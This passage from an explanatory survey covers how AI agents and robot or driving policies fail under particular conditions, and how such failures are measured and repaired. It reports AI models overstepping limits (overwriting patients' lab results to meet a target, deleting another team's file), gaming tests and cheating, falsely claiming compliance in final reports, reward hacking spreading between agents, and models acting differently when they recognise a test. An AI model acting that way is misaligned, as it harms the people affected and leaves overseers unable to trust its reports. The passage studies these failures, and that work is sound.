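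The two versions differ slightly in content as well as in where the rule appears. A user who states the rule also names the items it covers, while an agent that reads the rule in a document has to detect on its own that, say, a signature is missing. Part of the gap may therefore come from agents that had read the rule but didn't apply it to the right item. Of the 178 judged violations with persistence, 37 happened during a trial run or by mistake. The most common path was using an emergency option after the normal route was blocked, which accounted for 52 violations.

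The effect of persistence seems to come from the instruction to finish, not from the extra turns. When the automatic messages contained no instruction to continue, violation rates differed significantly from those without persistence in only one of 24 comparisons. In half of the 439 cases where an agent broke the rule only with persistence, it did so before any automatic message arrived.

An operator can't rely on the agents to report what they did. In 60 of the 178 judged violations, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied, and it disclosed the violation in only 67.

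Lee and colleagues tested only open models, in one software framework, and ran each combination of model, task and condition once. The averages are fairly precise, but one run is too few to estimate $v(x)$ for a single scenario. The agent could comply only by stopping, because the approvers were away and it had no way to send them a request. An agent in an ordinary office could often ask and wait, so these rates probably overstate how often the same models would break rules there.

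### Pressure to meet a target

A numerical target can lead an agent to break rules, much as an instruction to finish can. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an agent has ethical, legal or safety limits and a numerical target that is hard to meet honestly. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, attributed the other 25 patients' ineligibility to "data entry errors" and overwrote their lab results.

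Each scenario comes in two wordings. One tells the agent to make sure it reaches the target, and the other only mentions the target and what depends on it. Four language models judged the runs of 12 models. The results exclude each judge's verdicts on its own runs. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

On average, the wording made little difference. Across 473 pairs of valid runs, agents broke a limit in 34% of runs with the direct order and 29% with the softer wording. But in 80 pairs, the agent broke a limit under only one wording, and in 30 of those it was the softer one. Some of these differences may be due to chance because each pair had only one run per wording, although the researchers reduced randomness by setting the models to choose their most probable output.

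Two of the scenarios involved almost the same work, checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and writing up the result. The agent committed a violation in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Each figure comes from at most 24 runs, and Li, Fung and colleagues seem to have picked out this pair because of its contrast, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, a description such as "statistical reporting tasks" would be too broad to identify where these agents fail.

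Few of the violations occurred because a model did not know the rules. When the researchers later asked each model to judge its own runs, the models rated 247 of their 298 violations as unethical.

The scenarios are synthetic, and no person checked the judges' verdicts. The models are also no longer the newest, and newer versions weren't always safer. The rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, but fell from 55.6% to 43.8% between Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

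An explicit ban on cheating reduces it overall, but not in every model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when a prompt told them not to. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, so counting only web searches would overstate the improvement.

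Models can also cheat more when tasks are harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring function. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when an honest solution is within reach. That would fit the violations in *Unfinished-Bench*, where the full goal cannot be reached honestly, although most of its low-violation models still stopped rather than break the rules.

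### What other agents have done

When agents work in teams, each agent's messages become part of the conditions the others work under. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents shared a record of submitted work, and an agent counted as cheating if it passed an automated check without properly solving the task.

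Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems. When shown an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

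In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The fragile condition here is having a neighbour that has cheated, and each agent that cheats puts its own neighbours in that condition. The fragile mass can therefore grow during a single job, and it can't be estimated by testing agents alone.

### How much an average cheating rate can hide

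Most published comparisons of agents give one rate per model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, averages how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

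Each scenario has a weight of 1/25, so the rate in any one of them can be at most 25 times the average.

| Model | Average cheating rate | Highest possible rate in one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | About 20% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | About 28% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 100%, in up to two scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 100%, in up to four scenarios |

The two OpenAI models have average cheating rates low enough to rule out that they usually cheat in any one of the 25 scenarios. The two Gemini models' averages are too high to rule this out, so an operator would need their rate for each scenario. None of these averages limits how often the models might cheat in other scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the scores harder to game but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge which conditions the scenarios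 cover.

### Cues left over from training

A model can pass every standard test question and still misbehave when a prompt resembles something in its training data. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more broadly, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can reduce this effect by mixing good examples into the training data, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) that the model can still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue that resembles the bad examples.

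In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions and versions of the same questions related to the sea. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the three ordinary questions below.

| Question with a link to the sea | Misaligned answers |
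|---|---|
| Choosing historical figures for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Making quick money in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the same general questions with and without an instruction to answer in a code template that resembled the format of the insecure examples.

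| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no template | GPT-4o, template | GPT-4.1, no template | GPT-4.1, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The good examples probably have this effect because they come from a different kind of context from the bad ones. They correct the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation but do little to change it when the model is given a code template. A similar mismatch led a robot to choose its task based on the camera viewpoint.

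Fine-tuning on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of these examples, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With the template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way by default. The instruction can then become a cue for the behaviour. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of a Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but with the training instruction they did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A tester searching for instructions with a similar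 meaning would be unlikely to try one that says the opposite.

All of these are small fine-tuning experiments on older models, with artificial data. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation left less conditional misalignment when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, which is closer to how developers use inoculation. With the training instruction present, 11.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. The experiments show that a model can do well on standard questions and still misbehave often under other conditions, but they don't show how common this is in commercial models.

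### Models with a known weakness

A method for finding fragile regions is hard to judge if nobody knows where those regions are. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues published a way to build models with chosen weaknesses. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on school science questions labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half the training answers came from a character called Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other half came from Bob, who does the opposite. The trained model answers as each character about half the time.

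They then applied reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice nearly every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B.

A simple model explains why. Write the policy as a mixture of fixed characters $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

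If $r_i$ is the average reward that character $i$ earns in training and $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$ is the average for the mixture, following the gradient of the reward changes the parameters at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Characters that earn above-average training reward gain weight, and in the long run only those with the highest reward remain. The formula doesn't include how a character behaves outside training, so training on label A selects Alice along with her refusals under label B.

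The method also works with more elaborate weaknesses. In one version, the questions were labelled with years, and the model initially answered mainly those labelled 2024. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 taught it to answer those too, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

Because the builder knows exactly where such a model fails, a tester can measure how many runs a failure search needs to find the weakness and check whether a rule-learning method describes it correctly. Success would be encouraging but limited evidence, since a label at the start of a prompt is much easier to isolate than most natural cues. However, Barzdukas and colleagues got the same result without labels, using two sets of exam questions as the conditions.

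### Forecasting rare violations from a small sample

A chatbot or agent may handle billions of requests, so a violation too rare to appear in testing can still happen every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from the worst requests in a small sample. The method gives each request $x$ a violation rate $v(x)$ instead of a single pass or fail. For a specific harmful output, a tester can often calculate this rate directly from a language model, which isn't possible with a robot, even if the model would produce the output once in a million attempts. For broader kinds of output, the tester can estimate the rate by sampling many answers to each request.

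The forecast then works in three steps:

1. Convert each rate into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln v(x))$, which is higher for riskier requests.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score above each one: $\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
3. Extend the line to rarer requests.

Let $v_n$ be the violation rate that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving gives

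$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad -\ln v_n = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\ln v_n$ by the same factor. Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of this invented example. The factor is then one half, which means that each further step takes the square root of the violation rate:

| How rare the request is | Violation rate | Source |
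|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Sample |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Sample |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 56% | Forecast |

Running each sampled request once would probably have produced no violations, yet the forecast is that a million requests would include one that causes a violation more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest violation rate among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Some forecasts were very far off, so the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too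 low 72% of the time.

They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, across 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that give a model its role) covering different jobs and personalities. Even when no prompt in the sample made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by only 14 percentage points on average. The test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has to carry out a task.

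The method assumes that deployment brings more requests of the same kind. It also needs the sample to contain the beginning of the trend. Suppose a model misbehaves every time it sees a certain cue, the cue appears in one request in 100,000, and all other requests are nearly harmless. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain the cue, and its ten worst requests will not reveal the problem. Conditional misalignment could produce this pattern. Even a correct forecast describes only how bad the worst requests are, so a developer still has to find out what they have in common.

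### When the condition is the test itself

Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell a test from real work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They also cite reports of models reasoning about how a likely grading system would score them.

If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, then being tested is one of the conditions that affect its behaviour. Unlike the others, this condition is present in every test run the agent recognises and absent in real use. Adding more such runs doesn't help, because none of them sample the conditions of real use.

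If agents behave better when they think someone is checking, low violation rates are less trustworthy than high ones. GLM 5.3's 1% in *Unfinished-Bench* and Claude Opus 4.7's zero in ODCV-Bench could then be too low, whereas gpt-oss-120b's 89.7% would be hard to dismiss. Recognizing a test could also raise violation rates, if an agent breaks a rule because it thinks the scenario is an exercise in which nobody gets hurt.

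Training on tests could make the problem worse. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model from 20 characters, each of which answered questions under three of six labels and refused under the other three. After training on three of the labels, the model answered about 60% of the questions under those labels correctly and refused all the others. They use this to illustrate how a deceptive model might learn from its training which tasks fall outside it. The model in this experiment learned which character earned the reward, which involved no deception.

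A tester can treat recognition as another constructed factor by running the same task in a version that looks like a test and one that looks like real work. This works only if the agent doesn't recognize the realistic version as a test. Measuring $v(x)$ on real requests avoids this problem. Jones and colleagues suggest doing so during deployment, by tracking the highest violation rate seen so far and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk.

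## What happens when deployed systems meet fragile conditions, and do repairs hold?

Robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, so they provide the fullest record of what happens when a deployed driving policy meets a fragile condition. The best-documented case involves Waymo's cars encountering school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, at least on two-lane roads without a median.

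### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of this from the news and opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had probably been other cases, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

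Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

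Waiting for a bus seldom conflicts with keeping out of its way. The features for not blocking priority vehicles were older than the August release, but according to Waymo they caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. The change in predictions had exposed a wrong priority in those features.

The release was in broad use by mid-September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after the updates were complete. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

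### Did the repair hold?

Cameras on all 519 of the Austin school district's buses continued to record violations. In a letter of 20 November, the district counted 19 since the start of the school year. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, five of these came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. The incomplete rollout can't explain the later violations, including one on 1 December that Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters and one on 19 December, when a car drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus.

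By early March, the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Nineteen of the violations occurred in the roughly 13 weeks up to the letter and about six in the 15 weeks after it, so the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.4. Holidays account for part of the fall, and nobody has published how many buses the cars met in either period. The update probably helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

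One reason may be that the violations had several causes. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed, which doesn't fit a fault that makes a waiting car set off again. The update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which the recall report doesn't describe.

A violation on 12 January 2026 involved another kind of failure. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't impose rules. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the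 stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the assistant answered and one following the Waymo car. The board hasn't yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

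The claim that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence that the update failed than it sounds. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and there have been about 35 weeks of school since. If incidents had fallen from three a week to one, there would be 27 before and 35 after. Still, most of Austin's recorded violations came before the update was complete, so NHTSA must have counted many that aren't on Austin's list.

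### The crash record and the request to pause

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

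Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. For crashes with any reported injury, it also raises the human rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo does this analysis itself, but it publishes the data so that others can check it. Insurance claims give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers overall.

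These figures count only crashes, so they don't measure how often the cars pass school buses illegally without hitting anyone. They also combine many software releases. At two million miles a week, the nine weeks with the faulty release account for about 18 million miles, or 7% of the total.

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district argued that children were at risk while Waymo worked on a fix. Its letter cited a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. An assistant chief of the district's police said that human drivers tend not to reoffend once ticketed. About 98% of the drivers ticketed for passing a bus in the autumn term didn't get a second ticket that term.

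Waymo refused to pause and rejected the district's view of the risk. Its chief safety officer told a local station that the cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly", had caused no collisions in these incidents, and did better around school buses than human drivers (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The company has also cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries.

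Waymo could have made a stronger argument for its position. Its Austin cars had 0.52 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If people replaced their Waymo rides with rides in ordinary cars, there would be about 2.7 more such crashes for every million miles replaced. That estimate may be too high, because some of those trips wouldn't happen at all and professional drivers may be safer than the average driver. The pause would also shift risk from the children at the bus stop to everyone else on the road.

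Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every situation, which amounts to a separate limit for each condition. By that standard, avoiding crashes elsewhere can't make up for passing a school bus.

His comparison with human drivers is less convincing. He divides 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars and compares the resulting 12% with perhaps 1% of human drivers in Austin. But a robotaxi works all day, so it meets many more buses than a private car. If it met ten times as many, most of the difference would disappear. Waymo hasn't published the figures behind its claim to be better than human drivers, so neither side has shown whether robotaxis or human drivers commit more violations per bus they meet.

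### Other conditions found on the road

Robotaxi recalls in 2026 also concerned closed freeway lanes and police officers' hand signals. Both temporarily override the usual road layout or signals, and few trips involve either. Waymo's crash comparison is of little use for assessing closed freeway lanes, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

In October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. It had reports of four crashes in poor visibility, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor and respond properly. Because a driver is supposed to be watching, each crash involves a failure by the person as well as any failure by the system. The four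 reports also provide no measure of how often the system copes with fog.

### What incident records can show

Incidents after deployment can expose conditions that testers left out. Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, but they had apparently not tested enough cases in which the software classified a waiting car as an obstruction. A tester who varied only the bus, its lights and the weather could easily have missed those cases.

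Incident records rarely count the times when nothing went wrong. For school buses, the closest thing to a denominator is Waymo's figure of "thousands" of encounters a week. If that means 2,000, the cars met about 26,000 buses in the 13 weeks before the district's letter. The 19 violations in Austin would be 0.07% of these encounters, and ten times as many across the country would be 0.7%. Either rate could still be far above an acceptable limit, but "near a stopped school bus" would be too broad a description of where the policy usually breaks the rule. Waymo hasn't defined an encounter, so the count might include buses that aren't loading.

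When mileage data is missing, researchers sometimes compare shares of crashes instead of rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This can show that a crash type makes up an unusually large share of driverless cars' crashes, but not how often it happens per mile. If a company halves all its crashes except one type, that type's share rises even though those crashes are no more frequent.

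The number of reported violations also depends on who is watching for them. By January 2026, Austin had recorded 24 violations and Atlanta nine, while the Los Angeles school district had documented none, although Waymo drives about three times as far in Los Angeles as in Austin. Other districts didn't reply when Blad asked. The gap might reflect differences in streets, bus routes or cameras, and a district without cameras would have little chance of noticing a car that passed a bus without incident.

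Logs that accept every kind of complaint have the opposite problem. Austin's city log contains 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023, ranging from collisions to blocked traffic. Adding them up would give a burst of minor complaints more weight than a single serious failure.

### Narrowing the operating domain

The quickest response to a known fragile region is to stop running the policy there, as Waymo did in the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of the Thanksgiving storms. Waymo never tried a pause in Austin, so nobody has measured what one would have achieved there.

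How much driving time the operator gives up depends on how precisely it can describe the region. The hours that Austin's district asked for total eight hours and ten minutes each school day and include both rush hours. Koopman suggests narrower limits, such as avoiding bus stops around their scheduled times or using the district's bus-tracking system. He also suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, regardless of its lights. The car would then waste time behind parked buses, but it wouldn't depend on recognising the signals. In the January incident, such a rule might have kept the car waiting, provided the software had identified the vehicle as a school bus.

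An operating limit fails when it leaves out some of the conditions in which the system is fragile. A pause at school hours doesn't cover a bus on a midday field trip, and a list of scheduled stops is wrong whenever a bus runs late. A car can also meet the condition partway through a trip, when stopping may be dangerous. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked a street in Austin, and an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting had to take another route. Emergency officials said this didn't significantly delay the response, but the incident shows why stopping and waiting isn't always a safe fallback.

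### Retraining on targeted data

Narrowing the domain leaves the weakness in place, so developers usually want to retrain the policy as well. Extra data costs money, and randomly chosen data may mostly cover conditions the policy already handles. Choosing data that targets the policy's weaknesses can be much more efficient, as it was when RoboMD fine-tuned a robot policy on the highest-ranked failures.

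*It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested trained policies on two simulated tasks: passing a cube from one robot arm to another, and stacking one cube on another with a single arm. The policies succeeded in 96% and 90% of ordinary runs, respectively. Under 22 visual changes, such as new lighting, a different table surface or extra objects, their average success fell to 30% and 32%.

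None of these changes affected what the robot should do. The researchers could therefore show the policy an ordinary image and a changed image of the same moment and measure how much its action changed. For a stretch of $T$ time steps, they define the "action drift" as

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert N(a_t^{\text{changed}}) - N(a_t^{\text{ordinary}})\right\rVert,$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's action and $N$ puts the different parts of the action, such as joint angles, on a common scale. A policy that ignores the wallpaper has a drift of zero when only the wallpaper changes. The calculation requires no test runs, and it ranked the conditions well. The rank correlation between drift and failure rate was 0.88 for passing the cube and 0.95 for stacking.

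D'urso and colleagues chose retraining examples that covered many kinds of change in the robot's actions, giving more weight to large changes. Choosing only the examples with the highest drift could have meant retraining on 20 versions of the same mistake. They paired each changed image with the action from the original demonstration, so nobody had to record new demonstrations. The table gives average success rates over three training seeds.

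| Task | Data added | Ordinary runs | Average under changes | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | None | 96% | 30% | 4% |
| Passing | 20 random examples | 80% | 56% | 7% |
| Passing | 20 with the highest drift | 90% | 74% | 20% |
| Passing | 20 varied examples | 97% | 96% | 53% |
| Passing | Large random set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stacking | None | 90% | 32% | 0% |
| Stacking | 30 random examples | 87% | 60% | 10% |
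| Stacking | 30 with the highest drift | 92% | 63% | 22% |
| Stacking | 30 varied examples | 90% | 76% | 20% |
| Stacking | Large random set | 88% | 89% | 75% |

Twenty targeted examples improved cube passing about as much as 100 to 500 random ones. After targeted retraining, the stacking policy succeeded in 76% of runs on average under changed conditions, but in only 20% under the worst of them. A large random set did better on both measures, so targeted selection is mainly useful when data is scarce.

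The method can also repair only what is among the candidates. With held-out colours, shadows and objects, the targeted examples still helped in the passing task, but in stacking the methods performed more similarly, and large random sets transferred best. All the tests were in simulation, and three seeds are too few to establish the smaller differences.

A more dangerous error is to treat a relevant change as irrelevant. Suppose a developer paired images of a school bus with and without flashing lights and labeled "drive on" as the correct action for both. The car would stop for one image and not the other, so its drift would be high, and the retraining would teach it to ignore the lights. The method also can't detect changes that don't alter the image, such as a heavier cube.

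In December 2025, Waymo brought two cars to an Austin parking lot and spent four hours collecting data with seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. It isn't clear whether the cars on the road had received any software based on those tests by then.

### When a repair moves the region

Retraining changes the same network that handles every other condition, so it can cause failures elsewhere. In the passing task, retraining on 20 random examples raised success under changed conditions by 26 points but lowered it in ordinary runs by 16. D'urso and colleagues also found in early trials that weighting the repair data too heavily tended to make the policy worse under ordinary conditions.

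The average may not show such a shift. Suppose a developer retrains the policy that fails on rainy nights, and its success rate rises from 10% to 95% on those nights but falls from 99% to 89% on dry nights.

| Condition | Share of runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, wet or dry | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Dry night | 9% | 99% | 89% |
| Rainy night | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| All | 100% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

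With a floor of 90%, the fragile mass has grown from 1% to 9%, although performance in the new region is only one point below the floor. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the failures are. A developer who retested only rainy nights would miss the new region and report that the repair had fully succeeded.

An opponent can also find new conditions under which a repaired policy fails, as new attackers did after each repair to KataGo. This is less of a problem for driving policies, because other road users usually aren't trying to cause a crash. But anyone who wants to misuse a language-model agent can keep looking for a wording that still works.

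### Warnings at run time

If an operator can't list the dangerous conditions in advance, the robot might still be able to detect trouble as it develops. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present FIPER, which predicts failure from two signals:

1. **Unfamiliar observations.** A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network on images from successful runs. On unfamiliar images, the two disagree more.
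2. **Uncertain actions.** The policy generates many possible action sequences for the same observation, and FIPER measures how scattered they are.

The second signal uses entropy, which is low when the sequences fall into a few tight groups. A robot that could go left or right around a box may generate two very different plans with high confidence in each. A simple measure of spread, such as variance, would be high in this case and wrongly indicate uncertainty.

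FIPER adds up each of its two signals over a short window and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. Requiring both avoids stopping a robot just because it sees something new that it can handle. The thresholds come from a small number of successful runs, so setting up the alarm requires no failed runs. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

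Its statistical guarantee limits the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, on average over runs like those used for calibration, but it doesn't limit missed failures. When failures are rare, even a low share can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose the alarm goes off in 5% of successful runs and catches 80% of failures. In 10,000 runs of the original rainy-night policy, it would catch 151 of 189 failures but interrupt 491 successful runs, so about three in four alarms would be false.

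FIPER is also likely to miss failures in which the robot's observations are familiar and it chooses the wrong action with low uncertainty. The robot that chose its task from the camera viewpoint could fail this way, as could a car whose software ranks getting out of the way above waiting for a bus. Requiring both signals makes the alarm even less sensitive, because neither can trigger it alone.

A warning also needs a good response. In the January incident, the Waymo car stopped and asked for help, which is the response a run-time monitor is meant to trigger. The repair then depended on a person viewing the scene from another state, who got it wrong. Shielding avoids relying on a person by changing the action automatically, but it needs a reliable forecast of what each action will do.

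### Release gates

An update can create a fragile region, so a developer can retest the known fragile regions before each release and block any version that does too badly in one of them. Each region has its own threshold, so good results on dry days can't make up for failures on rainy nights.

The August 2025 release is the best argument for such gates, because it changed how the software predicted other road users and nothing about the change pointed to school buses in particular. A fixed set of school-bus tests might have caught the fault, but only if some of them led the software to classify the waiting car as an obstruction. The November update is a reason for caution about relying on gates, because Waymo released it "following successful validation" and the violations continued.

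Gates take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the violation rate in a region is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 runs without a violation. But a policy with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would pass this test only 74% of the time. With 20 regions, it would pass all 20 tests just 0.25% of the time, so the developer would almost never release it.

Longer tests that allow a few violations solve this. With 915 runs per region and at most four violations allowed, the confidence is the same, and the policy with a violation rate of 0.1% passes all 20 tests 95% of the time. Each release then needs 18,300 runs instead of 6,000, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on real hardware.

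Developers can also get a weak policy through a gate by trying repeatedly. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% in one region has about a 5% chance of passing that region's test. If a developer submits ten versions with this weakness, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Keeping some tests hidden and drawing new conditions for each version prevents developers from training on the test, but a weak version can still pass by luck. The threshold therefore has to become stricter as the number of attempts grows.

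A gate covers only the regions on the list. Developers can add each new failure to the list, as software engineers do with bugs, but only after it has occurred in use or in a search.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

Two standards for automated driving set out how to combine these measures. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it identify triggering conditions, assess the harm that could result, and then improve the function or restrict its use. They have to test known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. This work continues after release because incidents can reveal previously unknown scenarios.

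UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The argument must cover the system's whole life, including how people operate and maintain it. Developers also define indicators that would show when an assumption behind the argument no longer holds. For a robotaxi, one indicator could be the number of stopped school buses it passes per thousand encounters. A wrong answer from a remote assistant would count against the safety case just as a software fault would.

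Neither standard sets a maximum violation rate for a particular condition, so the developer has to propose and defend one. An indicator for school buses is useful only if somebody also counts the buses the cars stopped for.
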